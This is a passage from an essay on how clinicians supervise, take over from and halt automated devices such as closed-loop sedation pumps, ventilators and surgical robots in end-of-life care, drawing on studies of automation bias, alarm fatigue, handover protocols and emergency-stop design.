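Authorisation covers only the start of a procedure. Once a machine is running, someone has to supervise it, perhaps through a whole uneventful night, and be ready to take over within minutes if something goes wrong. People tend to be bad at waiting for a long time and then acting suddenly. Most of the evidence for this comes from aviation, driving, radiology and surgery, so its relevance to the care of dying patients is only inferred.

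### Losing track of a machine that works

A person taking over from a machine needs to know what it has been doing and why. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three levels, following the engineer Mica Endsley: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next.

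A nurse supervising a closed-loop sedation pump can understand the situation at three levels. At the first, she sees that the rate has risen three times in an hour. At the second, she knows whether the patient is becoming agitated or the sensor is coming loose. At the third, she can tell whether the pump is about to raise the rate again. A nurse who had set each rate by hand would already know all this, because she had to work it out to choose the rate.

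Human-factors researchers call the loss of this knowledge the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The name is slightly confusing, because a supervisor who lacks a current picture of the situation may still be formally on the loop, with a working stop button and the authority to use it.

A 1999 experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested which parts of a job can be automated without leaving people less able to take over when the automation fails. Thirty people ran a simulated control task in which the computer took over different combinations of monitoring, generating options, choosing between them and carrying out the choice, and sometimes failed. While the automation worked, people performed best when the computer carried out the choices. After a failure, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. A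 closed-loop pump automates this same part of the work. The experiment involved no patients, so it cannot show how large the effect would be on a ward.

Staff assigned to check a machine may have no good way of doing it, even if they pay attention. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, describe their earlier work on robotic spine surgery, where a robot can cut in the wrong place if its map of the patient does not line up with the X-ray image. People who looked at displays of the alignment could distinguish larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not reliably enough to catch a bad alignment. Software did not solve the problem, as one automated checker failed in more than 6% of cases.

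### Automation bias

A supervisor who has lost track of the details is likely to fall back on what the machine indicates. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine despite contradictory evidence.

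The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues studied how people respond when an automated aid misses an event or gives a wrong instruction. In their experiment, reported in *Automation*, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six.

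Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid did not prompt, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students followed the aid's wrong instructions in an average of 3.92 of six cases, and almost a quarter followed all six.

These students underestimated the machine, guessing that it flagged about 81% of events when it flagged 94%, yet they still failed to check it. Checking takes effort, and the aid was right so often that skipping the check usually did no harm. The aid also raised their overall rate of correct responses from about 84% to about 89%. A hospital could therefore find that an automated system reduces total errors while staff become much worse at catching those that remain.

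Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Five other indicators of fire were available, and the experimenters had reminded the pilots of them. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. The same pilots later said on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

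Clinical studies have found the same pattern with AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
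|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The drop in accuracy varies by setting, though. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people interpreting X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by only 4.8 when it was wrong, although among students it fell by 9.6. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them. A nurse could likewise score the patient's comfort before looking at the pump's display.

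Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to whether an AI aid is wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using an aid were right 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was not, but their confidence did not follow the aid's accuracy. They also reported somewhat more confidence with the aid on. The paper describes this increase as significant, although its p-value of 0.058 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. General training in AI does not seem to be enough to prevent errors when the aid is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial run in Pakistan in 2025, gave some doctors only correct recommendations and others a mixture of correct and wrong ones. Doctors given the mixture diagnosed less accurately than the others, even though they were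 free to ignore the recommendations.

All four clinical studies concern on-screen advice, so they mainly measure commission errors. A sedation pump is more likely to cause omission errors, because a nurse can take a reading that stays in range to mean that she has nothing to do. The flight simulator is a better comparison for supervising a pump, even though it is much further from medicine.

### Alarm fatigue

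Alarms can alert staff to problems that a machine would otherwise not signal, but people stop responding to alarms that are usually false, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), James Bliss and colleagues gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were genuine at different rates. About 90% of the participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were genuine, answering roughly half when half were genuine. This behaviour was reasonable on average, but it meant ignoring many real alarms.

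Hospital alarms are often unreliable. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital for *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (2017). Only about one alarm in 200 called for any action, and the median response time was 10.4 minutes. Nurses responded to alarms for potentially lethal heart rhythms in about a minute, which suggests they were sorting alarms by importance, not simply neglecting them. Responses slowed as the shift went on.

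The same thing happens with predictive software. In *The Cognitive Transaction*, Warner, Stucky and colleagues (2026) cite studies of sepsis warnings that performed well on paper but led to alert fatigue, frequent overrides and clinicians abandoning the tool. They argue that what the alert displays is part of the problem. An anaesthetist knows what to do about a blood oxygen reading of 88%, whereas a risk score of 0.73 comes with no reason or suggested action. The paper argues for more research and does not test better alerts, but its advice is easy to apply to a pump, where "line blocked" is a more useful alert than "infusion error".

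The sensible course during a ventilator withdrawal is to switch off alarms for changes that the care plan expects and keep the ones for a blocked line, an empty syringe, a detached sensor or a failing battery. If staff leave the oxygen and breathing alarms on, nearly every alarm will be irrelevant and they may miss a real fault among them, and they will also miss it if they silence everything.

### The takeover time budget

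Takeover works only if the clinician can finish it before the patient comes to serious harm. The time available has to cover four stages:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The time to notice a fault is measured from when the fault occurs rather than when the alarm sounds, so it includes the time the device takes to detect the fault and the time a person takes to reach the patient. The time to act includes the wait for a treatment to work.

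Research on driving shows that takeover times vary widely between people and situations. Levendovics and colleagues cite times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for drivers resuming control of an automated car in non-emergencies. In their own experiment, 15 drivers sat at the console of a da Vinci surgical robot, converted into a driving simulator, and typed text messages while the car drove itself. An alarm then sounded three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. Some alarms were false, and drivers were penalized for braking unnecessarily, so they had to look before reacting. Three seconds is near the bottom of the range for non-emergency takeovers, so a designer who assumed that everyone could respond that quickly would be planning for the fastest drivers.

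For a dying patient, there is usually more time, but each stage also takes longer. Suppose the line from a sedation pump becomes blocked, and the patient will be in severe distress 20 minutes later. At a low infusion rate, pressure in the line builds slowly, so the pump takes six minutes to detect the blockage. The times in the table are invented, except the ten minutes for a nurse two rooms away to arrive, which is roughly the median that Bonafide and colleagues measured.

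| Stage | Nurse at the bedside (minutes) | Nurse two rooms away (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Pump detects the blockage and sounds an alarm | 6 | 6 |
| Nurse reaches the patient | 0 | 10 |
| Nurse works out what is wrong | 1 | 2 |
| Nurse decides what to do | 1 | 1 |
| Nurse replaces the line and restarts the infusion | 4 | 4 |
| Sedative takes effect | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 17 | 28 |

The nurse at the bedside finishes with three minutes to spare. The other nurse finishes eight minutes late, although she makes no mistake and the pump works as designed. She needs an extra minute to understand the problem because she has not been watching the patient. To finish in time, she would have to arrive within two minutes of the alarm.

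Even if a better pump detected the blockage in two minutes instead of six, and a spare line at the bedside cut the repair from four minutes to one, she would still take 21 minutes. Getting there takes her longer than any other stage, so the hospital would gain most by moving her closer or sending the alarm to someone nearer. Ten minutes is a median, so half of responses take longer. A hospital that planned around it would be late half the time even if the total just fitted within the time available.

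A leak is more dangerous than a blockage because the pressure never rises and the pump gives no alarm. The first sign may be the patient moving or frowning. A nurse at the bedside can respond at once, unless she looks at the pump's display and concludes that all is well. If she checks only every hour, the patient may have been distressed for most of that time. The patient will suffer a little before anyone can notice, so staff can only aim to keep the distress short.

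Drills are the best way to find out how long takeover takes. Robotic surgery teams practise emergency undocking, in which they separate the robot from the patient so they can open the body or start chest compressions. The surgeon is at a console away from the operating table, so others do much of the physical work. They free the instruments from the tissue, withdraw them, detach the robot's arms from the tubes through which the instruments enter the body, and move the robot away. Although the decision to undock may take only a second, the team cannot open the body or start compressions until these steps are finished.

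An infusion pump is much easier to disconnect than a surgical robot, but a hospice could use the same kind of drill. Staff would trigger a test alarm without warning while the nurse was at the far end of the ward, and record when she arrived, identified the fault and restored the infusion. They should also run the drill at night, when fewer people are on duty. An announced drill at noon would measure only how fast the team can work, but most of the delay in the table occurs before work begins.

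### Who starts the takeover

A clinician can decide when to take over, or the machine can be designed to ask for a handover. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) points out that leaving this decision to a person requires them to watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next. Studies of automation bias suggest that people will do this poorly when the robot is usually right. Thompson and colleagues therefore built a robot that asks for help when its software is uncertain.

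The robot was a research version of the da Vinci, and its task was to pull a piece of raw chicken or beef into a target shape. Five neural networks, trained on the same simulated examples from different random starting points, each predicted the next movement, and the robot moved according to their average. The change in disagreement between the networks after the first step was a useful guide to failure. The amount of disagreement, which the researchers had expected to predict failure, was a poor one. Disagreement usually fell sharply in successful attempts, so the robot requested help if it did not fall far enough. A person then finished the task by remote control.

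The team set the thresholds using 30 attempts and tested them in 40 more. The robot would have failed in 21 of those 40 without help. Disagreement about where to move the instrument was a separate signal from disagreement about how to rotate it, and the results depended on which signal triggered the request.

| Trigger for requesting help | Failures missed (of 21) | False alarms (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
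| Position | 2 | 4 |
| Rotation | 2 | 8 |
| Either | 1 | 9 |

With the position signal, the robot and the person together succeeded in 95% of attempts, compared with 47.5% for the robot alone. Much of this gain comes from having a competent person immediately available whenever the robot requested help. The same signal did worse when the team moved to a two-armed task without adjusting the threshold. It produced seven requests in ten attempts, and only one was necessary.

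Thompson and colleagues also explain how to choose between triggers. A missed failure harms the patient directly, while a false alarm can cause harm elsewhere by taking a person away from other work. If $p$ is the chance that a false alarm leads to a failure elsewhere, and all failures are equally bad, the best trigger is the one that minimises

$$\text{missed failures} + p \times \text{false alarms}$$

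This gives $2 + 4p$ for the position signal and $1 + 9p$ for either signal, which are equal when $p$ is 0.2. The more sensitive trigger is therefore better unless at least one false alarm in five causes a failure somewhere else. That is unlikely when a spare surgeon is standing by, but more likely when one night nurse is covering a whole ward. The triggers differ by only one missed failure, which could be chance, so the figures illustrate the method but are weak evidence for choosing between them.

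The problem is more serious when failures are rare. More than half of the attempts in the test needed help, but a sedation pump might need it in only one check out of a hundred. At that rate, 1,000 checks would include ten real problems. A detector that performed as well as the position signal would catch about nine of them and raise about 208 false alarms in the other 990 checks, so only about one alarm in 24 would be genuine. Given how people respond to unreliable alarms, staff would probably start ignoring them. A detector for routine use needs a far lower false alarm rate than the one in this experiment, even if it misses failures at the same rate.

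As with the HOT-Bot proposal, requests for help cover only the uncertainty a machine can detect, and five networks trained on the same data can agree on the wrong answer. Similarly, Warner and colleagues write that an anaesthetist who disagrees with an AI system may be mistaken, but may also be responding to something the software cannot detect, such as the patient's expression or a pattern the anaesthetist has seen many times.

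Handover works best when both the machine and staff can trigger it. The machine should alert staff to sensor faults, blocked lines and readings unlike those it has processed before, since it can detect these sooner than a person can. Staff should examine the patient at fixed intervals whether or not it has alerted them, and should be able to take over without first having to show that the machine is wrong.

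There are options between full automation and full takeover by staff. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist surgeons, including a robot that moved more slowly when its estimate of the surgeon's actions was less certain. A pump could similarly make smaller changes when its signal was poor, and alert the nurse only if the signal stayed poor. This would reduce false alarms but leave the nurse less time to take over.

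### A handover in six steps

Once someone has decided on a takeover, control must pass without a gap. Colan and colleagues list the exchange of information between people and robots among the main unsolved problems in surgical assistance, and all the studies they reviewed were limited to simulations, models or tissue outside the body. The sequence below is an untested proposal for a sedation pump that borrows from handovers between pilots and between clinicians.

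| Step | What happens | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mode | The screen shows that automatic control is ending and that the pump is holding its present rate | The nurse thinks the pump is still adjusting the rate |
| 2. Last action | It shows that the pump lowered the rate at 02:10 | She lowers it again for the same reason |
| 3. Pending action | It shows that the pump has suspended a reduction due at 02:15 | The pump changes the rate after she has taken over |
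| 4. Reason | It shows that the brain-wave sensor has lost contact | She treats the patient for what is only a sensor fault |
| 5. Read-back | The nurse repeats the four items and accepts control | She has misread one of them |
| 6. Release | The pump confirms that only she can now change the rate | Each side relies on the other |

The machine's mode comes first in a handover because staff who are wrong about it can misunderstand everything else. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* notes that developers of automated anaesthesia have concentrated on keeping the patient stable during the operation and largely overlooked that anaesthetists must switch modes by hand at the beginning and end. An anaesthetist busy with several tasks at those moments could easily leave the system in the wrong mode.

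Good evidence supports read-back between people. Joan Barenfanger and colleagues, in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (2004), had laboratory staff ask for every result to be repeated. They found errors in 29 of 822 calls (3.5%) that would otherwise have gone into patients' care. Read-back to a pump is more awkward, and a single "OK" button would not be enough because people press such buttons without reading. The pump could ask the nurse to select the current rate and the reason for the handover from short lists, or she could say the four items aloud to a colleague who is looking at the same screen.

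The full sequence might take half a minute, which is reasonable for a failing sensor but too long if the pump is delivering far too much sedative. In an emergency, the nurse should be able to take control with one action and read the explanation afterwards. If the pump requests a handover and nobody accepts it, the pump should stay in fallback mode and alert a second person after a set time, because releasing control after sounding an alarm would leave the patient with nobody in charge.

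### Returning to automatic control

Handing control back to the machine can cause an overdose, but it gets less attention than taking control away. Thompson and colleagues leave this handover for future work, along with the question of when people feel confident enough to return control to a robot.

One problem comes from the controller's integral term, which adds up past errors. Suppose a nurse controls the pump by hand for 30 minutes while sedation stays two units short of the target. If the software keeps adding up the error during that time, the total reaches 60. With a gain $K_i$ of 0.1, the integral term would add six units a minute to the dose as soon as automatic control resumed. That is more than the opening dose of five in the earlier overshoot example, where the patient was fully awake.

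Engineers call this integral windup, and the standard solution is bumpless transfer. When control returns, the software discards the accumulated total and chooses a new value $I$ for the integral term, so that the first automatic rate equals the rate the nurse was using:

$$I = u_{\text{manual}} - K_p\,e$$

If her rate was three units a minute, the error is two, and $K_p$ is 0.5, then $I$ is two. The infusion continues at three units a minute and changes gradually from there.

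This prevents a sudden jump in the rate but does not account for an extra dose that the nurse gave from a separate syringe. That dose may not have taken full effect, and the controller would respond to the remaining error as if she had given nothing. Before switching back, she needs to enter any doses the pump did not deliver, check that the sensor is working and confirm that the target is still right. If she took over because the patient was grimacing although the sensor reading was in range, returning to the same target would recreate the problem. She should also stay for the first few adjustments, when a wrong setting is most likely to show.

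### Shift changes

The person supervising the machine changes more often than the machine's mode does. A patient under palliative sedation for three days might have nine or more nurses in succession, and staff can lose information about the patient or the pump at each handover.

I-PASS is the best-known structured method for spoken handovers between staff. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver, where the person taking over summarises what they heard. Amy Starmer and colleagues studied its introduction among junior doctors at nine children's hospitals in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, and spoken handovers took no longer than before.

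The study compared each hospital before and after the change, so other improvements over the same period may explain part of the effect. The programme also included training, observation and feedback, so a hospital that only printed the five headings on a card would not reproduce it. The study concerned doctors passing on information about children, most of whom were expected to recover, but with some changes the method fits a sedated patient well. The heading "Illness severity" is of little use when everyone knows that the patient is dying, so nurses could instead report how comfortable the patient has been and how they judged this.

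The other headings need to cover the machine as well as the patient. The incoming nurse has to know whether the pump is in automatic mode, who set the target and why, which alarms have sounded and which ones staff have switched off. The contingency plan should state what to do if the pump alerts staff to take over, and who will come if the nurse needs help. The two nurses should go through this at the bedside, where they can compare the description with the patient's face and the screen.

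It makes sense to avoid changing the supervisor and the device's mode at the same time. If a pump signals for a takeover ten minutes before the end of a shift, the outgoing nurse should normally complete the takeover and then explain it to the incoming nurse. Otherwise the incoming nurse has to learn about the patient and the fault at once, while the time allowed for the takeover is already running.

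### Dividing the work of supervision

Adding another person does not necessarily make supervision safer. *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by the same research group as the flight-simulator experiment, compared pairs with people working alone. Pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events the aid had not flagged and to follow wrong instructions. People trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but did not miss fewer events. Aviation Today's account of the research suggests that pairs did no better because people make less effort when they share a task and may treat the computer as another member of the team.

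Two people are more useful if they check different things. During a ventilator withdrawal, one nurse could watch only the patient and score distress, while a respiratory therapist watched the machine and announced each change in support before making it. The nurse would then have no reason to look at the screen, so she would not mistake a normal reading for a sign that the patient was comfortable. The FDA required a similar division for SEDASYS, under which the person managing sedation could take no part in the endoscopy.

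*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) predicts that surgeons will spend more time supervising and coordinating, that scrub nurses will oversee robots handling instruments, and that operating rooms will employ data scientists and engineers to keep the systems working together. It describes giving the whole team the same information as an advantage, since a nurse with evidence on a screen may find it easier to challenge a surgeon. It also warns that sharing responsibility with an AI model could leave people unsure who is in charge.

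The predictions assume a staffed operating room. In a hospice at night, automation is more likely to mean one nurse supervising more patients. Suppose she looks after six pumps, each pump produces a false alarm every two hours, and each false alarm takes her five minutes. She would spend 15 minutes of every hour on false alarms, so a genuine request would have a one-in-four chance of arriving while she was at another bed. Doubling the number of pumps would raise that chance to about one in two, even if each pump performed as before.

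A remote specialist could watch the pumps' data and work out what was wrong while the nurse walked to the patient. In the blocked-line example, this could save the two minutes she needs to understand the fault, but not the ten minutes she needs to arrive, and she would still have to examine the patient herself. The hospital would also have to decide which of them is the supervising clinician at each moment.

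## What a machine does when it is halted

Before a nurse stops a malfunctioning sedation pump, she needs to know what it will do when halted. It might cut off the sedative, continue at its current rate or wait for her to set a new one. All of these end automatic control, but they affect the patient differently. Engineers have thought hardest about halting in factories and, more recently, in surgical robotics, so most detailed examples come from those fields.

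### Several actions with one name

The crudest way to halt a machine is to cut its power. This works well for a saw, but an unpowered robot arm may sag unless it has brakes, and a ventilator with neither mains power nor a battery delivers no breaths. A machine can instead stop moving and hold its position under power, which keeps a surgical instrument still inside the body. Some machines withdraw, such as a robot that backs away from a surgeon's hand. A machine that gives continuous treatment can carry on at a fixed setting, as when a pump keeps infusing but no longer adjusts the rate. Such a machine can also return to manual control, so that a person makes every later change.

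IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for industrial machinery, defines three stop categories. In a Category 0 stop, the motors lose power immediately. In a Category 1 stop, the motors brake the machine and lose power once it is still. In a Category 2 stop, they brake the machine and keep their power afterwards. An emergency stop has to be Category 0 or 1, because a motor that still has power could start again if the controls are faulty.

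These categories were written for moving machinery and are of limited use for a pump. If a syringe pump's motor stops, the infusion stops under all three categories, and the patient wakes just as soon whether or not the motor still has power.

### Fallback mode

A more useful concept for closed-loop medical devices is the fallback mode, which a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. The US FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a non-binding guidance for manufacturers, takes this definition from an IEC standard. It treats safe fallback modes as part of handling patients who react unexpectedly, and warns that a safe response for one group of patients may not be safe for another. Stopping the sedative, as SEDASYS did, could leave a dying patient in distress.

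The IEC standard *Medical electrical equipment* (2020) separates the controller from the actuator, which delivers the treatment. Infusion pumps and ventilators are actuators. A fault in the controller therefore does not have to stop the treatment, but the designer has to decide what the actuator should do without the controller.

Suppose a closed-loop pump has averaged 4 units of sedative an hour and has just doubled the rate to 8 to settle a bout of agitation. The sensor then comes off, and nobody takes over for an hour. The patient gets 8 units if the pump holds its latest rate, 4 if it returns to the average, and none if it stops. In this case, holding the latest rate turns a correction meant to last a few minutes into an hour at double the usual dose. The average is safer unless the sensor was already giving false readings before it came off. A rate chosen in advance by the doctor avoids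 both problems, but someone has to update it as the patient's needs change.

Stopping the pump is safe only for a limited time. Suppose the sedative's effect halves every 30 minutes, and the patient becomes distressed when it falls below 60% of its usual level. The time until distress returns is

$$t = 30 \times \log_2\frac{1}{0.6} \approx 22 \text{ minutes}$$

If a restarted infusion takes five minutes to work, the nurse has about 17 minutes to examine the patient and decide what to do. These numbers are invented, but a hospital could estimate real ones for its own patients and include them in the pump's instructions.

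Fallback mode, as officially defined, applies only when the device detects a fault, so it would not have helped the man who was grimacing while his reading stayed in range. It also does not cover a nurse switching off automatic control because she disagrees with it. A device needs a preset state for that case too, normally the same one, so that staff have only one behaviour to remember. The IEC standard also excludes controllers whose feedback does not come from the patient. An ordinary syringe pump is therefore outside the standard, and so, apparently, is an eye-controlled infusion device such as AICO, because its eye tracker detects a command and does not measure a bodily quantity that the pump is meant to control.

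Returning to manual control works only if someone can still do the job by hand. The FDA warns that users may lose skill when a machine consistently makes the decisions for them. A nurse who has supervised automatic sedation for a year may be slower to find the right rate when the controller fails. Its guidance also describes the information a device should give when an automatic mode ends, such as the patient's state and what the device has delivered. A nurse who lacked this information would have to choose a rate without knowing how much sedative was still taking effect.

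### Four layers in a kidney-surgery robot

*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety system of an experimental robot in unusual detail. The robot removes tumours from model kidneys, which the team cast in a water-based gel from patients' scans. One arm cuts with an electrified needle while the other holds the tumour by suction. Before each cut, the robot takes a new image of the surface, and its software estimates where the tumour lies underneath and plans the cut. In eight procedures, the robot made 77 cuts and removed every tumour without cutting into it.

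People can intervene at several points, and each measure leaves something running.

| Layer | How it works | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | A supervisor approves or rejects each planned cut on a screen | The cut, before it begins | The procedure, with a new image and a new plan |
| Speed limit | Software caps movement in tissue at 2 mm per second | Nothing, but it gives people time to react | The cut |
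| Software halt | The supervisor shuts down the program that moves the arms | Both arms, with braking applied within 0.008 seconds | The current to the needle |
| Physical interlocks | An assistant blocks outside commands to the arms, or unplugs the needle | Movement or current, depending on which the assistant chooses | Whichever of the two the assistant leaves on |

The software halt bypasses the program that plans the operation, so it still works if that program is stuck halfway through a step. But the supervisor cannot switch off the needle from the computer, because the generator that powers it is not programmable. If the arm stops with the needle in tissue, the current will keep heating the same spot until the assistant unplugs the generator. A complete halt therefore takes two actions, and a team that had practised only one could wrongly believe the robot was safe.

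The speed limit determines how long the supervisor has to react. The robot aims to leave 6 mm of healthy tissue around the tumour. If the needle turned straight towards the tumour, the time before it arrived would be

$$t = \frac{\text{margin}}{\text{speed}} = \frac{6 \text{ mm}}{2 \text{ mm/s}} = 3 \text{ seconds}$$

This is about the best the supervisor can hope for, because it assumes that the needle starts 6 mm away. The thinnest part of the margin averaged 2.17 mm across the eight procedures, and the needle would cross that in 1.1 seconds. Someone already watching with a hand on the control might stop it in that time, but many of the drivers in the takeover research described earlier needed longer just to take back the steering.

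Reaction time also matters only if the supervisor can see the error. Surgeons often cannot tell that they have cut into a tumour until a laboratory examines the tissue hours or days later. Kilmer and colleagues also tested a simpler version of the robot that took one image at the start and planned every cut from it. In three of four trials, it cut into the tumour. In the fourth, the supervisor halted it because the needle had come too close to the suction pad. That danger was visible, but in the other three trials the tumour was hidden under other tissue when the robot cut into it.

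For this reason, the team treats plan approval as the main protection against an unintended cut. The eight successful procedures fit this view. The supervisor rejected 20 plans, usually because the software's picture of the kidney did not match the real organ, and there were no emergency halts. Most end-of-life procedures are slow enough for the same kind of check.

The gel kidneys do not bleed. In a living patient, a robot that froze after cutting a blood vessel would meet every engineering criterion for a safe halt, but the patient would keep losing blood until the surgical team moved the robot's arms out of the way and controlled the bleeding by hand.

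### Holding still and staying stopped

In *ARTS*, Ge, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose a Category 2 stop for a three-armed research robot for keyhole surgery. The stop button acts through a safety relay, a hardware switch that works independently of the robot's software. The arms brake and then hold position under power, and in tests the held tool drifted by no more than 0.014 mm. They move again only after a separate reset. Each arm also has an emergency stop that cuts its power, and the generator for the cutting current has its own switch, so here too no single button stops everything.

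The team also found that a tool moving at 10 mm per second travelled another 0.72 mm after someone pressed the button, and a tool moving at 100 mm per second travelled another 7.76 mm. At the higher speed, a tool that was 6 mm from a tumour when the supervisor pressed the button would still reach it. The two robots use different arms, so the figures do not transfer exactly, but they show why a stop button needs to be combined with a speed limit.

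Holding still is a good choice for a halted arm with an instrument inside the body, because the arm could tear tissue if it sagged. But if the arm is already pressing on something, such as a patient's hand, holding still would keep the hand trapped, and it would be safer for the arm to back off or go slack.

*RoboAssist* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that retreats in this way. The robot fetches instruments and hands them to a surgeon in simulated operations. During a handover, an AI model checks the camera images for unexpected movement or closeness. If the model detects a risk, the robot moves away. It can resume by itself once the model classifies the situation as safe.

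A second system monitors the robot's joints for abnormal force, excessive speed or persistent shaking. It triggers a latched stop, meaning one that remains in force after its cause has gone. The rule is

$$\ell_t = e_t \lor (\ell_{t-1} \land \lnot r_t)$$

The robot is stopped whenever the monitor detects a problem, and it stays stopped until a recovery command arrives from outside. A recovery command sent while the problem persists has no effect, which protects against someone pressing "resume" repeatedly to clear a warning.

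The joint monitor responded to abnormal force in about 0.02 seconds, whereas the camera-based system took 4.8 seconds to respond to a risk. Jia and colleagues note that the two times are not strictly comparable because they were measured from different events. Still, almost five seconds is a long time when a robot is reaching towards someone's hands. In five trials where the cameras could not see the danger, adding the joint monitor raised the rate of protective responses from 40% to 100%. That is too few trials to estimate reliability, but the result supports using a halt that does not rely on the same sensor as the system it must stop.

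ARTS and RoboAssist both require a deliberate act before the machine restarts after a serious stop. RoboAssist requires this only when the robot itself shows signs of malfunctioning, and allows an easy restart when a person has come too close. A sedation pump could likewise require a deliberate act after its motor runs at the wrong speed, but allow an easy restart after a sensor briefly loses contact as the patient turns over.

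### Emergency stop or brief correction

Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that users tend to let a flawed process continue when an emergency stop would mean a long and costly restart. Some find unofficial ways around it. He proposes a third option, called an intervention, in which the user pauses or adjusts the system for a limited time while it stays active in the background, and normal operation then resumes.

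His example is the automatic braking system in trucks. It sometimes brakes unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended it briefly and signalled when it was active again would solve both problems.

A nurse turning a sedated patient faces a similar choice. The movement disturbs the sensor, and the pump may change the dose in response to false readings. If she can only shut the controller down and spend ten minutes setting it up again, she may well leave it running despite the risk. A five-minute pause that holds the infusion at its current rate would let her turn the patient without that risk. She might also want to control the rate herself for a while, or set a deeper target during a painful dressing change. Herrmann includes all of these among his types of intervention, which he ranks by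 how much planning they require from the user. If she has to pause the pump every time she turns a patient, he would take that as a sign that the system needs permanent changes, such as a better sensor.

The argument is intuitively convincing, but Herrmann derived his ranking by analysis and did not test it. The kidney robot offers some indirect support. Rejecting one of its plans required only a new image and a new plan, and in one procedure the supervisor rejected eight. That procedure took almost 18 minutes, compared with about 10 for the other one on the same model kidney, although trouble with the suction grip may explain part of the difference. People evidently use a correction that is easy to make, but nobody tested whether this supervisor would have rejected fewer plans if each rejection had meant restarting the robot.

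Making a machine easy to restart is unsafe when nobody knows why it stopped. A pump that has delivered the wrong amount once may do so again, so it should stay latched until someone has found the cause or replaced the pump. An easy restart is also unsafe if a nurse gave an extra dose during the pause and has not entered it. In these cases, a timer that restarts automatic control would be worse than no timer.

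Implanted defibrillators show how an easily reversed halt can go wrong at the end of life. With most models, staff can suspend shocks by placing a magnet on the skin over the device, which can deliver shocks again when the magnet comes off. This is useful in an emergency when nobody nearby has the programming equipment. But if the magnet slips, a patient who has refused further shocks may receive one. Reprogramming takes more effort but is better for a lasting decision, because it cannot be undone by accident.

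Automatic resumption is hardest to justify for an assisted-dying infusion, because a patient who halts one may have changed their mind. If the device resumed after a set time, it would treat silence as consent to die. Any restart should require the patient to begin the whole process again, including a conversation with a clinician. This would burden a patient who halted the device by mistake, but continuing against a patient's wishes would be a much greater harm.

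### Halting end-of-life devices

No trial appears to have compared different ways of halting these devices in dying patients, so the table is based on how the devices work and what happens to the body when they stop.

| Device | What halting does | Distress it may cause | What staff must do next | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedation infusion | Stops delivery, while sedative already given wears off over minutes or hours | The original symptoms may return, perhaps before the patient can speak | Examine the patient, then restart the infusion, change the rate or relieve the symptoms another way | None in ordinary use; after an overdose, when failing breathing has caused fatal harm |
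| Ventilator during a withdrawal | Pauses the reduction in support, restores full support or turns the ventilator off, depending on the control | Breathlessness, if support stays too low | Treat the breathlessness, then continue or reverse the withdrawal according to the patient's wishes | When lack of oxygen has caused fatal harm, which is hard to predict and may be minutes after support ends |
| Implanted defibrillator | Prevents further shocks, usually leaving pacing on | Usually none; halting pacing as well may cause faintness or breathlessness | Check that the setting has changed, record it and tell the family and other staff | For a shock, the moment of delivery; for death, minutes into an untreated dangerous rhythm |
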